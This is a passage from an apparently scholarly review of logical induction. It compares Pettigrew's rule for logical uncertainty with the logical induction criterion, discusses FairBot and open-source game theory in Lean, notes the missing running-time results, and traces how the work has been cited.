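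Dogramaci objected that a rule of this kind requires nothing, because any logical truth could still be in doubt for somebody. Pettigrew replies that the rule still constrains each person on whatever she has ruled out. Dogramaci's own solution is to judge how people revise their probabilities over time, for example when they learn a proof.

Pettigrew's rule is stricter than the logical induction criterion in that it applies now, not only in the limit, but it requires much less about patterns. Under his rule, a person who has not calculated a digit of pi may assign a 90% probability to its being a 7, and she may keep doing so for later digits even after finding that only a tenth of the first million are 7s. A logical inductor could not do this forever if the digits are pseudorandom.

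Pettigrew also offers an answer to the question of what to think about, which LIA can't address. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a person's decisions worse by her own expectations. Pettigrew concludes that she should work out a logical fact when the expected benefit outweighs the effort of reasoning, so a being that could reason without effort would have to be logically omniscient. It would be irrational for him to doubt logical laws that he has derived a hundred times and could derive again with almost no effort, but a first-year student may reasonably be unsure of them.

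This rule also has gaps. A person's probabilities for a few sentences usually fit many different weightings of the possible worlds, and more thinking can be worthwhile under some weightings but not others. Pettigrew says that the person is obliged to think further only if it is worthwhile under all of them.

### How far the work has spread

Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that logical inductors would replace the all-knowing reasoners of game theory and economics. Games between programs that can read each other's code would be a natural place to start. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate, but such a program has no intermediate degree of confidence. Levine suggests that a logical inductor's price for "the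 opponent cooperates" could provide that degree of confidence while the search for a proof continues.

However, the open problem that Levine sets at the end of that discussion is about the length of proofs, not logical induction. Recent technical work has followed the same direction. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) presents a theory of such games in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The paper uses Lean partly because language models can search for new proofs in it. Nobody seems to have published a Lean version of logical induction and, given that help with proofs, the reason seems more likely to be a lack of interest than the difficulty of the task.

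Progress on running times has also been limited. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) pointed out that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation it needs. With a theory that did both, researchers could predict the results of some machine learning experiments without running them. The running-time theorem for BRIAs is a step toward such a theory for decisions, but there seems to be no comparable result for logical inductors.

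Christiano and colleagues cite the long paper. Kosoy's paper also builds on the long version, since it dates from May 2017, two months before the TARK paper came out. Oesterheld and colleagues cite the TARK paper in a paper for the same conference. Their citation is weak evidence that peer-reviewed publication brought in new readers, because their coauthor Demski had been discussing the subject with Garrabrant since before the Benford test. Kosoy and Christiano also knew the work early on. The closest engagement with logical induction has therefore come largely from people who had heard about it before it appeared at a conference.

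A citation count would hide most of this because it would give three different uses the same weight: Kosoy rebuilt the market for a new purpose, *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* mentions logical induction among related work, and Christiano and colleagues cite it to explain why they need something else. Scholarly indexes may also count the long paper and the TARK paper separately or merge them, and they often miss forum posts, where much of the discussion of logical induction took place.
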